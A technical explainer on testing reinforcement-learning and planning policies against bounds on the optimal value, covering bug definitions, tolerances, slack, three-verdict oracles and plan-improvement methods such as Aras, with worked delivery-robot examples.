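# Testing a reinforcement-learning policy when the optimal value can only be bounded

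## What counts as a policy failure, and why the optimal value matters

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training software to make sequences of decisions. An agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to make its total reward as large as possible. Training produces a policy, which is a rule that picks an action for every situation the agent may meet. Learned policies, many of them neural networks, play games, solve planning problems and steer simulated cars, but they are not guaranteed to act well in situations that training rarely covered. Policy testing is the search for situations in which a policy acts badly.

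Software testers can often compare a program's output with the correct output, but for a policy there is usually no correct output to look up. The natural standard of comparison is the highest total reward that any policy could have collected from the same situation, but in most problems of realistic size nobody can compute it. Testers can often get a bound instead, which is either a total that the best policy certainly reaches or one that it cannot exceed.

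### States, rewards and values

Researchers usually model the environment as a Markov decision process. Each state describes the situation fully enough that what happens next depends only on that state and the agent's action. The action leads to a new state, possibly at random, and a reward function assigns a number to each pair of state and action.

Suppose a delivery robot moves on a four-by-four grid of squares. Its state consists of its current square and its remaining battery charge. It can move one square in any of four directions, or wait. Every action uses one unit of charge and earns a reward of −1. The run ends when the robot reaches the customer's door, which earns a further +20, or when it runs out of charge before reaching the door, which earns −10.

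The value of a policy π in a state s, written V^π(s), is the total reward that π collects on average when it starts from s:

V^π(s) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + … ], with s₀ = s

Here E stands for the average over everything random in the environment, and γ is the discount factor, which shrinks rewards that arrive later. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, introduces the value as a plain sum over a finite run, which amounts to γ = 1. Eniser, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Using Action-Policy Testing in RL to Reduce the Number of Bugs*, keep γ strictly below 1, so that the total stays finite even when a run never ends. The optimal value V*(s) is the highest value that any policy reaches from s, and the gap is the difference between the two:

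Δ(s) = V*(s) − V^π(s)

Suppose the robot has ten units of charge and stands four moves from the door. The shortest route earns 20 − 4 = 16. The learned policy takes two steps away from the door before turning back, so it needs eight moves and earns 12. With γ = 1, the gap is 4. With γ = 0.9, the two values fall to 11.14 and 3.87, and the gap grows to 7.27, mostly because the later delivery is discounted more. Changing the discount factor can therefore change which states look bad to a tester, even though the robot drives the same route.

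### Failures that no policy could avoid

If the robot starts on the same square with three units of charge, the door is still four moves away. Whatever the robot does, it acts three times, stops short, and collects −13. That total is far worse than 12, but it is the best available from this state, so the gap is zero and the policy has not failed. Someone who ranked the two states by score would report the wrong one as the failure.

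Much of the older work on testing sequential decisions searched for behaviour of the environment that led to a failure, such as a collision, and counted every failure it found, whether or not the policy could have avoided it. Steinmetz, Fišer and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging a Policy*, objected that such a search makes sense only where failures are avoidable by design. Eniser, Gros and colleagues, in *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations*, give the examples of traffic that leaves a car no way to avoid a crash and a two-legged robot already too far off balance to recover. Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning*, contrast a crash in which an object runs into the car with one in which the car accelerates towards a wall, and only the second is caused by the policy.

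Steinmetz and colleagues proposed calling a state s a bug in π if V^π(s) differs from V*(s), that is, if some other policy does better from s. Sievers, Eisenhut and Hoffmann (2026) still use this notion in *Policy Comparison Oracles for Action Policy Testing*.

Taken literally, this definition counts even a route one move too long, or a difference in the third decimal place, as a bug. Outside the planning literature, it is more useful to add a tolerance ε, the largest gap the tester will accept, and to count s as a bug only if Δ(s) > ε. The robot's detour is then a bug at ε = 2 and acceptable at ε = 5. The tester has to choose ε, in units of reward, by judging how much lost reward matters in the application, because the mathematics does not determine it. *Learning from the Test* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) includes such a threshold in its test, which compares a policy with a second, separately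 trained one, but sets it to zero in all its experiments.

When the environment is random, a policy's value is an average over possible outcomes, so failures should be compared by probability. In their paper on relaxations, Eniser and colleagues count a state as a bug if the policy fails from it with a higher probability than the lowest that any policy could achieve. A policy that crashes from a state with probability 0.3 has no bug there if no policy can crash less often. A single crash doesn't prove a bug, even if the tester replays the same random events and finds a policy that survives them, because the decision that led to the crash may still have been the safer one on average over everything the traffic might have done. Eniser and colleagues call this situation a "seed-bug" and use it as a practical stand-in for a bug. In a deterministic environment, the two are the same.

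### Bad states and bad actions

Steinmetz and colleagues attribute a bug to a state, although the mistake may seem to lie in an action. They considered reporting a state only when no optimal policy takes the action chosen there, but rejected that alternative because of a small example.

In a simple example, a door connects two rooms, s₁ and s₂, and each room has its own exit to the goal. A policy has value 1 if it reaches the goal and 0 if it never does, so detours don't lower its value. Going from s₁ to s₂ is optimal if the policy then takes the exit in s₂, and the same holds in the other direction. A policy π that chooses the connecting door in both rooms walks back and forth forever, even though each choice on its own belongs to some optimal policy. Checking each action separately would therefore find no bug, but under the state-based definition both rooms are bugs, because V^π = 0 and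 V* = 1 in each.

A little algebra shows what goes wrong. Let the loss of an action be the amount by which the best achievable total drops when the agent takes that action and behaves optimally afterwards. In a deterministic environment, if π moves from s to s′, then

Δ(s) = loss of the action at s + γΔ(s′)

The delivery robot's gap of 4 comes from its two steps away from the door, each of which loses 2 (the step itself and the step that undoes it); the other six moves lose nothing. In the two rooms, every action has a loss of zero, but the gap of 1 passes back and forth between the rooms without end. This cannot happen in ordinary discounted reinforcement learning, with γ below 1 and bounded rewards, because the term left over shrinks towards zero as the run continues, so a policy whose every action is optimal is optimal as a whole. The problem can arise where zero-cost actions are possible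 or where the aim is to maximise the probability of reaching a goal, and much of planning takes one of these forms.

The same equation also shows a drawback of the state-based definition, which is that a state inherits all the losses that come after it. Jain and colleagues point out that if a car accelerates towards a wall, the state in which it turned a corner 27 steps earlier is also a bug, although the turn itself may have been fine. The number of bugs therefore doesn't tell a developer how many mistakes the policy made. Steinmetz and colleagues tested a policy for Blocksworld, a standard puzzle about stacking blocks, and found that about 64 per cent of the test states were bugs in the sense that the policy missed a reachable goal. There were about 145 test states per task on average, and the bugs among them formed fewer than eight connected regions. Each region doesn't necessarily have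 a single cause, but eight is probably closer than the raw count to the number of things worth a developer's attention.

To repair a policy, a developer wants to know which action was wrong. In work on safety, Jain and colleagues define a fault as a state and the action the policy takes in it, where a safe policy exists from that state but the action can lead to a state from which none exists. A fault is harder to prove than a bug, because proving a bug takes only one better policy, while proving a fault also requires showing that every policy is unsafe from some state the action can lead to.

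### The objective of the test and the reward used in training

V^π and V* depend on a definition of "better", which does not have to be the reward the policy was trained on. Steinmetz and colleagues use the term testing objective for whatever the tester chooses to measure. It may be the cost of reaching a goal, whether the policy reaches the goal, or whether it avoids a stated failure. They argue that the simpler objectives often make more sense. For example, a learned driver does not have to minimise travel time perfectly, but it does have to avoid crashes.

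The choice of failure criterion can reverse the verdict on a policy. On Gripper, a benchmark in which a robot carries balls between rooms, the policy that Steinmetz and colleagues tested solved all 35 tasks and reached the goal from every test state, so it had no bugs in goal-reaching. But Aras, a tool that tries to improve a given plan, found a lower-cost plan for 90 per cent of those states. Their tolerance was zero, so even a plan one step too long counted as a failure. The percentage therefore doesn't show how much cost the policy wasted, which for most purposes one would want to know before calling the policy bad.

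A policy can also be optimal for its training reward and still have bugs under another objective. Designers often train for safety indirectly, by giving a positive reward for reaching the goal and a large penalty for entering an unsafe state. If the penalty is finite, the highest average reward may come from a fast route with a small risk of a crash. A policy that takes this route then has no gap from the optimal value under the training reward. Jain and colleagues use a worst-case objective, under which a policy is unsafe if any possible run reaches an unsafe state. Under that objective, the starting state is a bug whenever a slower, safe route exists.

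The gap cannot reveal a fault in the objective itself. Suppose the delivery robot scrapes its casing along the wall whenever it takes the shortest route, and the reward function contains no term for scratches. An optimal policy will keep scraping the wall and still have a gap of zero in every state. He et al. acknowledge this limit. They take the training reward as the reference and treat its design as a separate research problem. They suggest that a practitioner with a further concern write it into the reward and run the test again, which works only for concerns that somebody has already thought of.

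### Why nobody simply computes the optimal value

V* is easy to compute for the delivery robot because sixteen squares and ten levels of charge make only 160 states, and a laptop can work backwards through all of them in an instant. But adding twenty parcels, each of which may lie on any square, raises the number of states to roughly 2 × 10²⁶.

Clever search skips most of those states, but no general method avoids the difficulty, because deciding whether a state is a bug includes planning as a special case. If a policy never reaches the goal from any state, then under the goal-reaching objective a state is a bug exactly when a plan exists from it. A procedure that recognised every bug would therefore also determine whether any given planning problem has a solution. Similarly, when the objective is to minimise cost and the policy follows a known plan, the starting state is a bug exactly when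 a lower-cost plan exists, so the procedure would also determine whether the known plan is optimal.

People learn policies mainly where planning takes too much computation, but fully checking those policies would require optimal planning. Eniser and colleagues write in the relaxations paper that knowing the optimal policies "defeats the scalability of testing". Steinmetz and colleagues judged an exact test of cost-optimality completely infeasible for most of the planning domains in their experiments. Simpler objectives can be easier to test. If an agent can undo the effects of all its actions, a plan exists from every state, so any failure to reach the goal is a bug and no further search is needed to identify it. Jain and colleagues likewise found that deciding whether a crash was avoidable can take fairly little computation.

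Elsewhere the tester has to settle for a test oracle, a procedure that confirms some bugs and leaves other states undecided. Many oracles rely on bounds. A pessimistic bound L(s) is a number that is at most V*(s). The value of any concrete policy at s is such a bound, because the best policy does at least as well. An optimistic bound U(s) is a number that is at least V*(s), and it often comes from an easier version of the problem, such as the robot's floor with all obstacles removed. A bound's slack is its distance from V*(s). Only the pessimistic bound can confirm a bug.

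### Reading papers that minimise cost

So far, higher values have been better. Planning papers mostly minimise cost instead, which reverses the inequalities. In *On Picking Good Policies*, Eisenhut, Fišer and colleagues write h*(s) for the minimum cost of a plan from s, and call s a bug if the policy's run from s has a higher cost. Defining value as negative cost converts between the two conventions.

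| Quantity | Higher is better | Lower cost is better |
|---|---|---|
| Result of the policy | V^π(s) | cost of its run, −V^π(s) |
| Best possible result | V*(s) | h*(s) = −V*(s) |
| Gap | V*(s) − V^π(s) | cost of the run − h*(s) |
| Pessimistic bound | L(s) ≤ V*(s) | upper bound on h*(s) |
| Optimistic bound | U(s) ≥ V*(s) | lower bound on h*(s) |

If cost counted only moves, the delivery robot's detour would cost 8 and the optimal route 4. As values these are −8 and −4, so the gap is 4 either way. Upper and lower bounds are easy to confuse because changing the sign swaps them. An upper bound on cost is pessimistic, while the "admissible heuristics" of the planning literature are optimistic because they never overestimate the cost.

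Infinite costs also need a convention. A run that never reaches the goal has infinite cost, and so does the optimum when no plan exists. The difference between two infinite costs is undefined, but the comparison that Eisenhut and colleagues use still works. Infinity is not greater than infinity, so a state from which no plan reaches the goal is never a bug.

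## Three verdicts from two bounds, and how slack becomes error

A tester can find out how a policy performs from a given state by running it. In a deterministic environment one run gives V^π(s), and in a random one the average over many runs approximates it. For now we assume, as Steinmetz and colleagues do in their analysis, that the tester knows V^π(s) exactly. Even then, as Levin, Belomestny and colleagues (2021) point out, the tester does not know how far the policy is from the optimal one.

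### The decision rule

Suppose the tester has a pessimistic bound L(s) and an optimistic bound U(s), with higher values better again. By definition, L(s) ≤ V*(s) ≤ U(s). Subtracting V^π(s) from all three terms turns the bounds on the optimal value into bounds on the gap:

L(s) − V^π(s) ≤ Δ(s) ≤ U(s) − V^π(s)

The verdict follows from comparing the two ends with the tolerance ε:

- If L(s) − V^π(s) > ε, the gap exceeds the tolerance, and the tester confirms a bug.
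- If U(s) − V^π(s) ≤ ε, the gap lies within the tolerance, and the tester clears the state.
- Otherwise the state stays undecided.

No state can satisfy both conditions, because L would have to be larger than U. If a test program confirms and clears the same state, either a bound or the policy value is wrong, so a check for this is worth including.

A tester should use the highest available pessimistic bound and the lowest available optimistic bound. The tested policy's own value is always a pessimistic bound, but it can never confirm a bug because it makes L − V^π zero.

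Operations researchers often work with this pair of bounds. *Information Relaxations and Duality in Stochastic Dynamic Programs* presents a method for computing upper bounds on the optimal value, to complement the lower bounds from simulating a heuristic policy. *Information Relaxation and A Duality-Driven Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Programs* (2020) uses the pair to judge a policy, which must be close to optimal if the gap between its value and the upper bound is small enough. If the gap is large, the policy may be poor or the bound may be loose, and a tester with no other pessimistic bound cannot tell which.

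Reinforcement-learning researchers have their own version of the clearing rule. *Policy Certificates* (Dann, Li and colleagues, 2018) proposes that a learning algorithm output a certificate before each episode, which is a run of a fixed number of steps. The certificate is a number that, with high probability, is at least as large as the current policy's gap. The algorithms in the paper already compute an optimistic bound on the optimal return to decide what to explore, and the certificate combines this with a lower bound on the policy's own return. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2026) recommends deploying a policy only when the certificate falls below the desired tolerance, and collecting more data if it stays large. More data can improve both the policy and the bound during training, but only the bound when testing a fixed policy.

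Many test oracles have two outcomes. In *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, the oracle runs the policy and maps the resulting trajectory to pass or fail. A two-outcome oracle for suboptimal behaviour has to count undecided states as either passes or failures. A similar problem arises when a tester uses depth-limited search to check whether a task is solvable, as in *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (2025). Finding a plan proves that the task is solvable, but if the search reaches its depth limit without finding one, a longer plan may still exist, so recording the task as unsolvable would be a guess.

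### What slack does to each verdict

Write ℓ = V* − L for the slack of the pessimistic bound and u = U − V* for the slack of the optimistic bound. Neither can be negative. The tester knows their sum, U − L, but not how it divides between them, because that depends on V*. Substituting the slacks into the two differences gives

L − V^π = Δ − ℓ

U − V^π = Δ + u

and the decision rule becomes a statement about the true gap:

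- The tester confirms a bug exactly when Δ > ε + ℓ.
- The tester clears the state exactly when Δ ≤ ε − u.
- The state stays undecided when ε − u < Δ ≤ ε + ℓ, a band of width ℓ + u = U − L.

Pessimistic slack therefore works like an unintended increase in the tolerance. With a specified tolerance of ε = 5 and slack of ℓ = 12, the tester can find only gaps above 17.

Optimistic slack lowers the largest gap the tester can clear. The gap is never negative, so if u exceeds ε, no state satisfies Δ ≤ ε − u, and the tester cannot clear even an optimal policy. Dann and colleagues had to rule out an extreme case of this. In their setting, an episode has H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, so no gap can exceed H, and a certificate of H is always valid but uninformative. They therefore require the certificates to become small as learning continues. One version of this requirement limits the sum of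 the certificates over any number of episodes, and a stricter version limits how many certificates may ever exceed a given threshold.

The planning literature uses zero tolerance, so clearing a state requires an optimistic bound equal to the policy's own result. This is easier when plan costs are whole numbers, as they often are, because a fractional bound can be rounded up. If every action costs 1 and a relaxation proves that any plan costs at least 7.2, then any plan must cost at least 8, so a policy that reaches the goal at cost 8 is optimal.

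The hardest states to decide are those whose gap is close to the tolerance. At ε = 5, showing that a gap of 5.1 exceeds the tolerance requires a pessimistic slack below 0.1, and showing that a gap of 4.9 is within it requires an optimistic slack of at most 0.1. A wrong verdict also matters least for these states if the tester chose ε as a rough judgement of how much lost reward is acceptable.

### One state in numbers

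Suppose a policy scores V^π = 70 from some state. A planner finds a route worth 73, so L = 73, and an easier version of the problem with the obstacles removed gives U = 88. The tolerance is 5.

The planner's route proves that the policy is not optimal. At zero tolerance that would confirm a bug, but an improvement of 3 isn't enough at ε = 5. The state is a bug only if V* is above 75, and the bounds place V* between 73 and 88, so the verdict is undecided.

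If V* is 85, the gap is 15, three times the tolerance. The pessimistic slack is 12, so the test would confirm a bug only if the gap were above 17. A tester who treats "not confirmed" as a pass would miss this bug.

If V* is 74, the gap is 4 and the policy is acceptable. The optimistic slack is now 14, so a tester who treats U as the optimum computes a gap of 88 − 70 = 18 and raises a false alarm.

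In both cases the tester has the same three numbers: 70, 73 and 88. The case also determines which bound is worth improving. If V* is 85, U can never fall below 85, so only a higher pessimistic bound can decide the state. If V* is 74, no planner will find a route worth more than 74, so only a lower U can decide it. Since the tester doesn't know V*, they may spend some of the computing time on the bound that cannot decide the state.

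Here is the same state, A, next to one confirmed and one cleared state:

| State | V^π | L | U | Gap is at least | Gap is at most | Verdict at ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 73 | 88 | 3 | 18 | undecided |
| B | 60 | 73 | 88 | 13 | 28 | confirmed |
| C | 84 | 84 | 88 | 0 | 4 | cleared |

In state C the planner again found only a route worth 73. The policy's own value of 84 is higher, so it replaces the planner's as the pessimistic bound.

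Reporting the range of the gap along with the verdict helps readers who prefer a different tolerance. The gap for state A is between 3 and 18, so the state counts as a bug under any tolerance below 3 and is cleared under any tolerance of 18 or more.

### How many bugs a given slack hides

How many bugs a tester misses depends on how far the bugs' gaps exceed the tolerance. For illustration, we assume that this excess, Δ − ε, is exponentially distributed with mean 10, so small excesses are common and large ones rare. We also assume that the pessimistic slack ℓ is the same in every state. We chose both assumptions to make the arithmetic easy, and they don't come from data.

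The tester misses any bug whose excess is at most ℓ, which under these assumptions happens with probability 1 − e^(−ℓ/10). The last column of the table shows the total excess of the missed bugs divided by the total excess of all bugs.

| Slack ℓ | Bugs missed | Total excess missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 39% | 9% |
| 10 | 63% | 26% |
| 20 | 86% | 59% |

With a slack of 5, half the average excess, the tester already misses 39 per cent of the bugs, and with a slack of 20 it misses 86 per cent. Any bug rate that the tester computes from confirmed cases is too low by the same proportion. The last column is more encouraging at small slacks, because the tester misses the mildest bugs first.

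That reassurance depends on the slack being equal in every state. A planner that runs out of time may return nothing, and then the only pessimistic bound left is V^π. The slack in that state equals the whole gap between V^π and the optimal value, so the tester misses the bug however large it is. If the planner fails in a random 39 per cent of states and finds the optimum in the rest, the tester again misses 39 per cent of the bugs, but now also misses 39 per cent of the total excess on average. Planners probably don't fail at random, though. States that are hard for the planner may also be hard for the policy, and then the misses would include a disproportionate number of the worst bugs.

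Results from Sievers and colleagues show that differences in slack matter in practice. They tested a policy for Ferry, a planning benchmark about carrying cars by boat, with several oracles on the same 4,674 states, all of which the policy solved. An oracle based on Aras confirmed 6.8 per cent of the states as bugs. Their strongest oracle, which also compared related states and tried alternative policies saved during training, confirmed 17.6 per cent. Each confirmation is a proof, so at least 17.6 per cent of the states were bugs, and the Aras oracle missed at least 61 per cent of them. The tolerance was zero, so in each missed case Aras had failed to find even a one-step improvement.

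Optimistic slack has a similar effect on clearing. Suppose the gaps of the acceptable states are spread evenly between 0 and the tolerance of 5. An optimistic slack of 2 then leaves 40 per cent of these states undecided, and a slack of 5 leaves nearly all of them so. When the slack exceeds 5, no state can be cleared.

### Using an estimate in place of a bound

Often the tester has neither bound, only an estimate of the optimum, such as the output of a neural network trained to predict values. This estimate equals V* + e, where e is its unknown error. If the tester treats the estimate as the optimum, the computed gap is Δ + e, and the tester reports a bug when Δ > ε − e.

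A positive error lowers the threshold and causes false alarms, while a negative error raises it and makes the tester miss bugs. Suppose again that V^π = 70 and ε = 5. If V* is 74 and the estimate is 77, the tester computes a gap of 7 and reports a bug, although the true gap is 4. If V* is 78 and the estimate is 74, the tester computes a gap of 4 and passes the state, although the true gap is 8. The error can change sign from one state to the next, so a single test run may contain both kinds of mistake.

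Treating a bound as though it were the optimum is a special case in which the tester at least knows the sign of the error:

| Number treated as the optimum | Tester reports a bug when | Possible mistake |
|---|---|---|
| L | Δ > ε + ℓ | misses bugs with Δ up to ε + ℓ |
| U | Δ > ε − u | false alarms for Δ above ε − u and up to ε |
| V* + e | Δ > ε − e | misses if e is negative, false alarms if e is positive |

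If an estimate's error is proven to be at most η, subtracting η from the estimate gives a pessimistic bound, adding η gives an optimistic one, and the three-verdict rule applies again. For instance, with an estimate of 77 and η = 1, V* lies between 76 and 78. The gap is at least 6, which confirms a bug at ε = 5. With η = 3, the gap could be anything from 4 to 10, so the state stays undecided.

*Leveraging Prior Knowledge in Reinforcement Learning via Double-Sided Bounds* (Adamczyk, Tiomkin and Kulkarni, 2023) shows how to get such a bracket from any bounded estimate. The method compares the estimate for a state and action with the immediate reward plus the discounted estimate for what comes next. The difference is the residual, which is zero everywhere for an exact value function. The main result is for a variant of reinforcement learning that also penalizes the agent for departing from a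 reference policy. In that variant, the upper and lower bounds differ by γ/(1 − γ) times the difference between the largest and smallest residuals. At γ = 0.99, a difference of 0.1 gives a bracket 9.9 wide, too wide to clear most states if the tolerance is 5.

The guarantee also requires the largest and smallest residuals over all states and actions. In their experiments, Adamczyk and colleagues instead use the largest and smallest in a finite batch of data, which they acknowledge is not exact. This may be harmless during training, but a tester who does the same can no longer prove either verdict, because both ends of the bracket are then estimates and each may lie on the wrong side of V*.

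### Why an optimistic bound cannot confirm a bug

Only L appears in the confirmation rule, but planning researchers have developed many optimistic bounds that they would like to use in test oracles. Steinmetz and colleagues investigated whether this was possible. Their results use a tolerance of zero and cover both minimisation and maximisation. In what follows, higher values are better.

Proposition 8 is the basic rule for one state. If L(s) > V^π(s), then s is a bug, because the gap is at least L(s) − V^π(s), which is positive. The rule requires L to be a lower bound on the optimal value and to exceed the policy's value. If an optimistic bound of 88 replaces L and the policy scores 70, the difference is 18, but the gap may be zero because 70 may be optimal. If L is 73 and the policy scores 84, the difference of 11 shows only that the planner did worse than the policy.

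The next three propositions compare two states. Steinmetz and colleagues generate test states by fuzzing, a software-testing technique in which the tester modifies an input to try to provoke an error. Here the tester takes a random walk from a state s₀ to another state s. They call s a fuzzing bug relative to s₀ if the gap is larger at s, that is, if Δ(s) > Δ(s₀). Since Δ(s₀) is never negative, every fuzzing bug is a bug.

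This seems to offer a way to confirm bugs without finding anything better than the policy. Suppose the policy's value drops by 20 between s₀ and s. If the tester could show that the optimal value dropped by at most 12, the gap between the two values must have widened by at least 8. Optimistic bounds should help, since limiting a change in V* requires both an upper and a lower bound.

Proposition 9 lists the ways in which a gap can widen. The change in the gap equals the change in the optimal value minus the change in the policy's value, which leaves three cases:

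- (a) The policy's value changes by more than the optimal value, and it falls.
- (b) The optimal value changes by more than the policy's value, and it rises.
- (c) Both change by the same nonzero amount, with the policy's value falling and the optimal value rising.

Case (c) is of no practical use, because the tester would need to know the exact change in V*.

Proposition 10 covers case (a). The optimal value lies between L(s₀) and U(s₀) at s₀ and between L(s) and U(s) at s, so it cannot change by more than the larger of |U(s) − L(s₀)| and |L(s) − U(s₀)|. If the policy's value falls by more than this from s₀ to s, s is a fuzzing bug. For example, suppose the policy scores 80 at s₀, where V* lies between 80 and 84, and 60 at s, where V* lies between 72 and 86. The two distances are 6 and 12, so the optimal value changed by at most 12, while the policy's value fell by 20.

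Proposition 11 covers case (b). If L(s) is above U(s₀), the optimal value is at least L(s) − U(s₀) higher at s than at s₀. If the policy's value changed by less than that, the gap has widened. Suppose U(s₀) = 55 and L(s) = 75, while the policy scores 50 at s₀ and 60 at s. The optimal value rose by at least 20 and the policy's value by only 10.

Both tests are correct but redundant, because Theorem 12 shows that whenever Proposition 10 or Proposition 11 confirms s, Proposition 8 also confirms it with the same bounds. In the first example, L(s) = 72 and the policy scores 60, so the tester already had proof of a better policy. The same is true in the second, where L(s) = 75 and the policy again scores 60.

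To prove this, Steinmetz and colleagues assume that L(s) is at most V^π(s) and show that neither two-state test can then succeed. In the test for a falling policy value, the order from lowest to highest is L(s), V^π(s), V^π(s₀), U(s₀). The policy's drop lies between L(s) and U(s₀), so those bounds are at least that far apart. As far as the tester knows, the optimal value may have fallen just as much as the policy's did. In the example, lowering L(s) from 72 to 58 raises the possible fall in V* from 12 to 26, so a policy drop of 20 no longer proves anything.

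For the test with a rising optimal value, the order from lowest to highest is V^π(s₀), U(s₀), L(s), V^π(s). The policy's value has risen across the whole distance between U(s₀) and L(s), so it cannot have changed by less than that distance, as the test requires.

A shorter argument gives the same result for any number of states and any tolerance. Suppose L(s) is no more than V^π(s) + ε. Then V*(s) could equal the larger of L(s) and V^π(s) without contradicting any of the bounds, and in that case s is not a bug. Bounds on other states don't rule this out, because each restricts the optimal value only at its own state. A procedure that reported s as a bug on this evidence would therefore sometimes be wrong. The argument fails if the tester knows how the optimal values of different states are related. *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* (Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues,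 2023), for example, computes dominance functions that limit the difference between two states' optimal costs.

A tester who relies on separate bounds therefore needs a pessimistic bound that is better than the policy's own value. Sievers and colleagues still apply this criterion in 2026. They work with costs, so they confirm a bug when a stored upper bound on the optimal cost is lower than the cost of the policy's run. The bound doesn't have to come with an explicit plan. Where the agent can undo every action, the guarantee that some plan exists is already such a bound.

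The theorem is less discouraging if the tester knows the maximum slack of an optimistic bound, because subtracting that slack gives a pessimistic bound. In state A, a proof that U = 88 is at most 10 too high would give L = 78 and confirm a gap of at least 8. Most optimistic bounds come without such a proof.

Optimistic bounds can also speed up the search for a better plan. Suppose the policy reaches the goal at cost 10, and a search has found the first part of another route at cost 6. If the lower bound on the remainder is 5, the complete route costs at least 11, so the search can drop it. Steinmetz and colleagues mention this kind of search as a promising option. The tester still has to find a lower-cost plan before confirming the bug.

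### Clearing requires the optimistic bound

Clearing a state, by contrast, depends on U. If U(s) exceeds V^π(s) + ε, the bounds allow V*(s) to equal U(s), which would make s a bug, and raising L cannot exclude that. Even if a planner searches for a week without finding anything better than the policy, the tester has no proof that nothing better exists unless the search was exhaustive, in which case it also supplied an optimistic bound.

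Under the goal-reaching objective, V^π and V* can only be 0 or 1. If the policy reaches the goal, V^π = 1, and the state is cleared because no policy can do better. If the policy fails, V^π = 0, and there are three possibilities. A plan found by some other method gives L = 1 and confirms a bug. A proof that the state is a dead end, from which the goal is unreachable, gives U = 0 and clears the state. With neither, L = 0 and U = 1, and the state remains undecided. Steinmetz and colleagues aimed to confirm bugs, but their test generator also clears some states before testing begins. It calculates an optimistic estimate, h^max, for each candidate state and avoids those that h^max proves to be dead ends.

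Steinmetz and colleagues' results for MatchingBlocksworld, a variant of the block-stacking puzzle with dead ends, show how much an optimistic bound can leave undecided. They wrote a special-purpose oracle for this domain that determines exactly whether the goal is reachable. On average, only 1.1 per cent of the test states from which the policy failed were bugs. The rest were dead ends that h^max had not recognised, so U was 1 although V* was 0. In Floortile, another domain with dead ends, 4.6 per cent were bugs. If a tester had treated U = 1 as the optimum and counted every failure as a bug, roughly 99 per cent of the reports in MatchingBlocksworld and 95 per cent in Floortile would have been false alarms.

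## Confirming bugs by finding a better plan or a better policy

The most direct way to get a pessimistic bound above the policy's value is to find something that does better from the same state. In a deterministic environment, this can be a plan, a fixed sequence of actions. A plan that beats the policy by more than the tolerance proves that the policy has a bug.

The tester can check a plan by running it once in the same environment as the policy, so even an unreliable planner or a half-trained network can supply proof of a bug. The plan also shows the developer one way the policy could have done better. In a random environment, the tester instead needs an alternative policy with a higher average return, because a worse policy can score higher in a single run by chance.

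The planning methods below minimise cost, so a better plan is a cheaper one.

### Running a planner

The simplest method is to give the test state to a planner and compare its plan with the policy's run. Eisenhut and colleagues tried three planners in their 2023 work on metamorphic oracles, with a limit of 30 minutes per state. The first, A* search with an optimistic cost estimate, returns an optimal plan if it finishes, so the tester knows exactly how far the policy's run is from optimal. The second, Enforced Hill Climbing, searches outward from the current state until it finds one that looks closer to the goal, moves there, and repeats. The third, which they stopped after 1,000 steps, always continues from the state that looks closest to the goal.

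The two faster planners do little to minimise plan cost. This doesn't matter when the policy never reaches the goal, because any plan then confirms a bug. When the policy does reach the goal, a fast planner often returns a plan that costs at least as much as the policy's, which doesn't confirm a bug. On Gripper, where the policy reaches the goal but wastes moves, Enforced Hill Climbing confirmed 64 per cent of the states as bugs and A* confirmed 83.8 per cent. Aras, which starts from the policy's own plan, confirmed 84.1 per cent. A* finds every bug in the states it finishes, so it must have run out of time or memory on some of the states that Aras confirmed.

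### Improving the policy's own plan

A policy that reaches the goal has produced a plan, and improving that plan may be much easier than planning from scratch. *Action Elimination and Plan Neighborhood Graph Search* (Nakhost and Müller, 2010) describes the two methods that make up Aras.

Action elimination looks for unnecessary actions in the plan. It removes the first action, then steps through the rest and removes any that have become impossible. If the remaining actions still reach the goal, it keeps the shorter plan. Otherwise it restores the removed actions and tries removing the next one.

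The delivery robot that walked two squares away from the door and back again is an easy case. When the algorithm removes the first move, the robot stays on its starting square, so the next three moves, which start from other squares, are impossible and are removed too. The last four moves lead from the starting square to the door, so the plan is cut from eight moves to four.

But if the robot goes around three sides of a shelf when it could have passed along the fourth, each move depends on the one before, so removing any of them breaks the plan. Even when some actions can be removed, the algorithm may not find the best set to remove, because that problem is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves it efficiently in general.

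The second method, plan neighbourhood graph search, can find the way past the shelf. It searches from every state along the plan, stopping each search after a fixed number of states. It then merges the searched areas and the original plan into one graph and computes the lowest-cost route through it. Merging matters because a shortcut may begin in one area and end in another. In an example from Nakhost and Müller, separate searches from each state find no improvement, but the merged graph contains a plan whose cost is lower by 5.

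For a plan of 100 actions and a limit of 1,000 states per search, the graph has at most 101 × 1,001 states, or about 100,000. Aras then doubles the limit and repeats the process from the best plan so far, until it runs out of time or memory. The result never costs more than the original plan, because the graph always contains that plan.

Aras works best on problems made up of loosely connected subtasks, such as transport problems, where one part of the plan can change without affecting the rest. It is less effective when a better plan has to differ throughout. It also explores low-cost actions first, so it may miss an improvement that begins with a high-cost one. If Aras returns the plan unchanged, it has found nothing better nearby, but a completely different plan may still have half the cost.

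Aras also needs a plan to start from, so it cannot help with states from which the policy fails to reach the goal. For those states, Eisenhut and colleagues ran Enforced Hill Climbing instead.

### Looking a few steps ahead

Steinmetz and colleagues also tried a method that uses the tested policy itself to find bugs. From the test state, it tries every possible sequence of two actions and then lets the policy take over. The state is a bug if any of these new runs has a lower total cost than the policy's original run. The method also confirms that a failure to reach the goal is a bug if the policy reaches the goal in one of the new runs.

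This works well when the policy makes an isolated mistake and would act sensibly from a slightly different position. The robot's detour is an example, if the policy takes the robot straight to the door once the search has moved it two squares closer. The method is likely to miss a mistake that comes ten steps later, because the policy will usually make it again whatever first moves the search chose. It also misses a mistake that the policy makes everywhere.

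Steinmetz and colleagues stopped at two actions because running the policy was slow. They tested ASNets, a type of neural network for planning problems, which typically needed at least 0.2 seconds to choose an action. With ten actions in each state, there are 100 two-action openings. If the policy runs for 100 steps after each one, testing a single state takes 2,000 seconds, or more than half an hour. Eisenhut and colleagues later saved some of this time by stopping each run once its cost reached the original run's cost.

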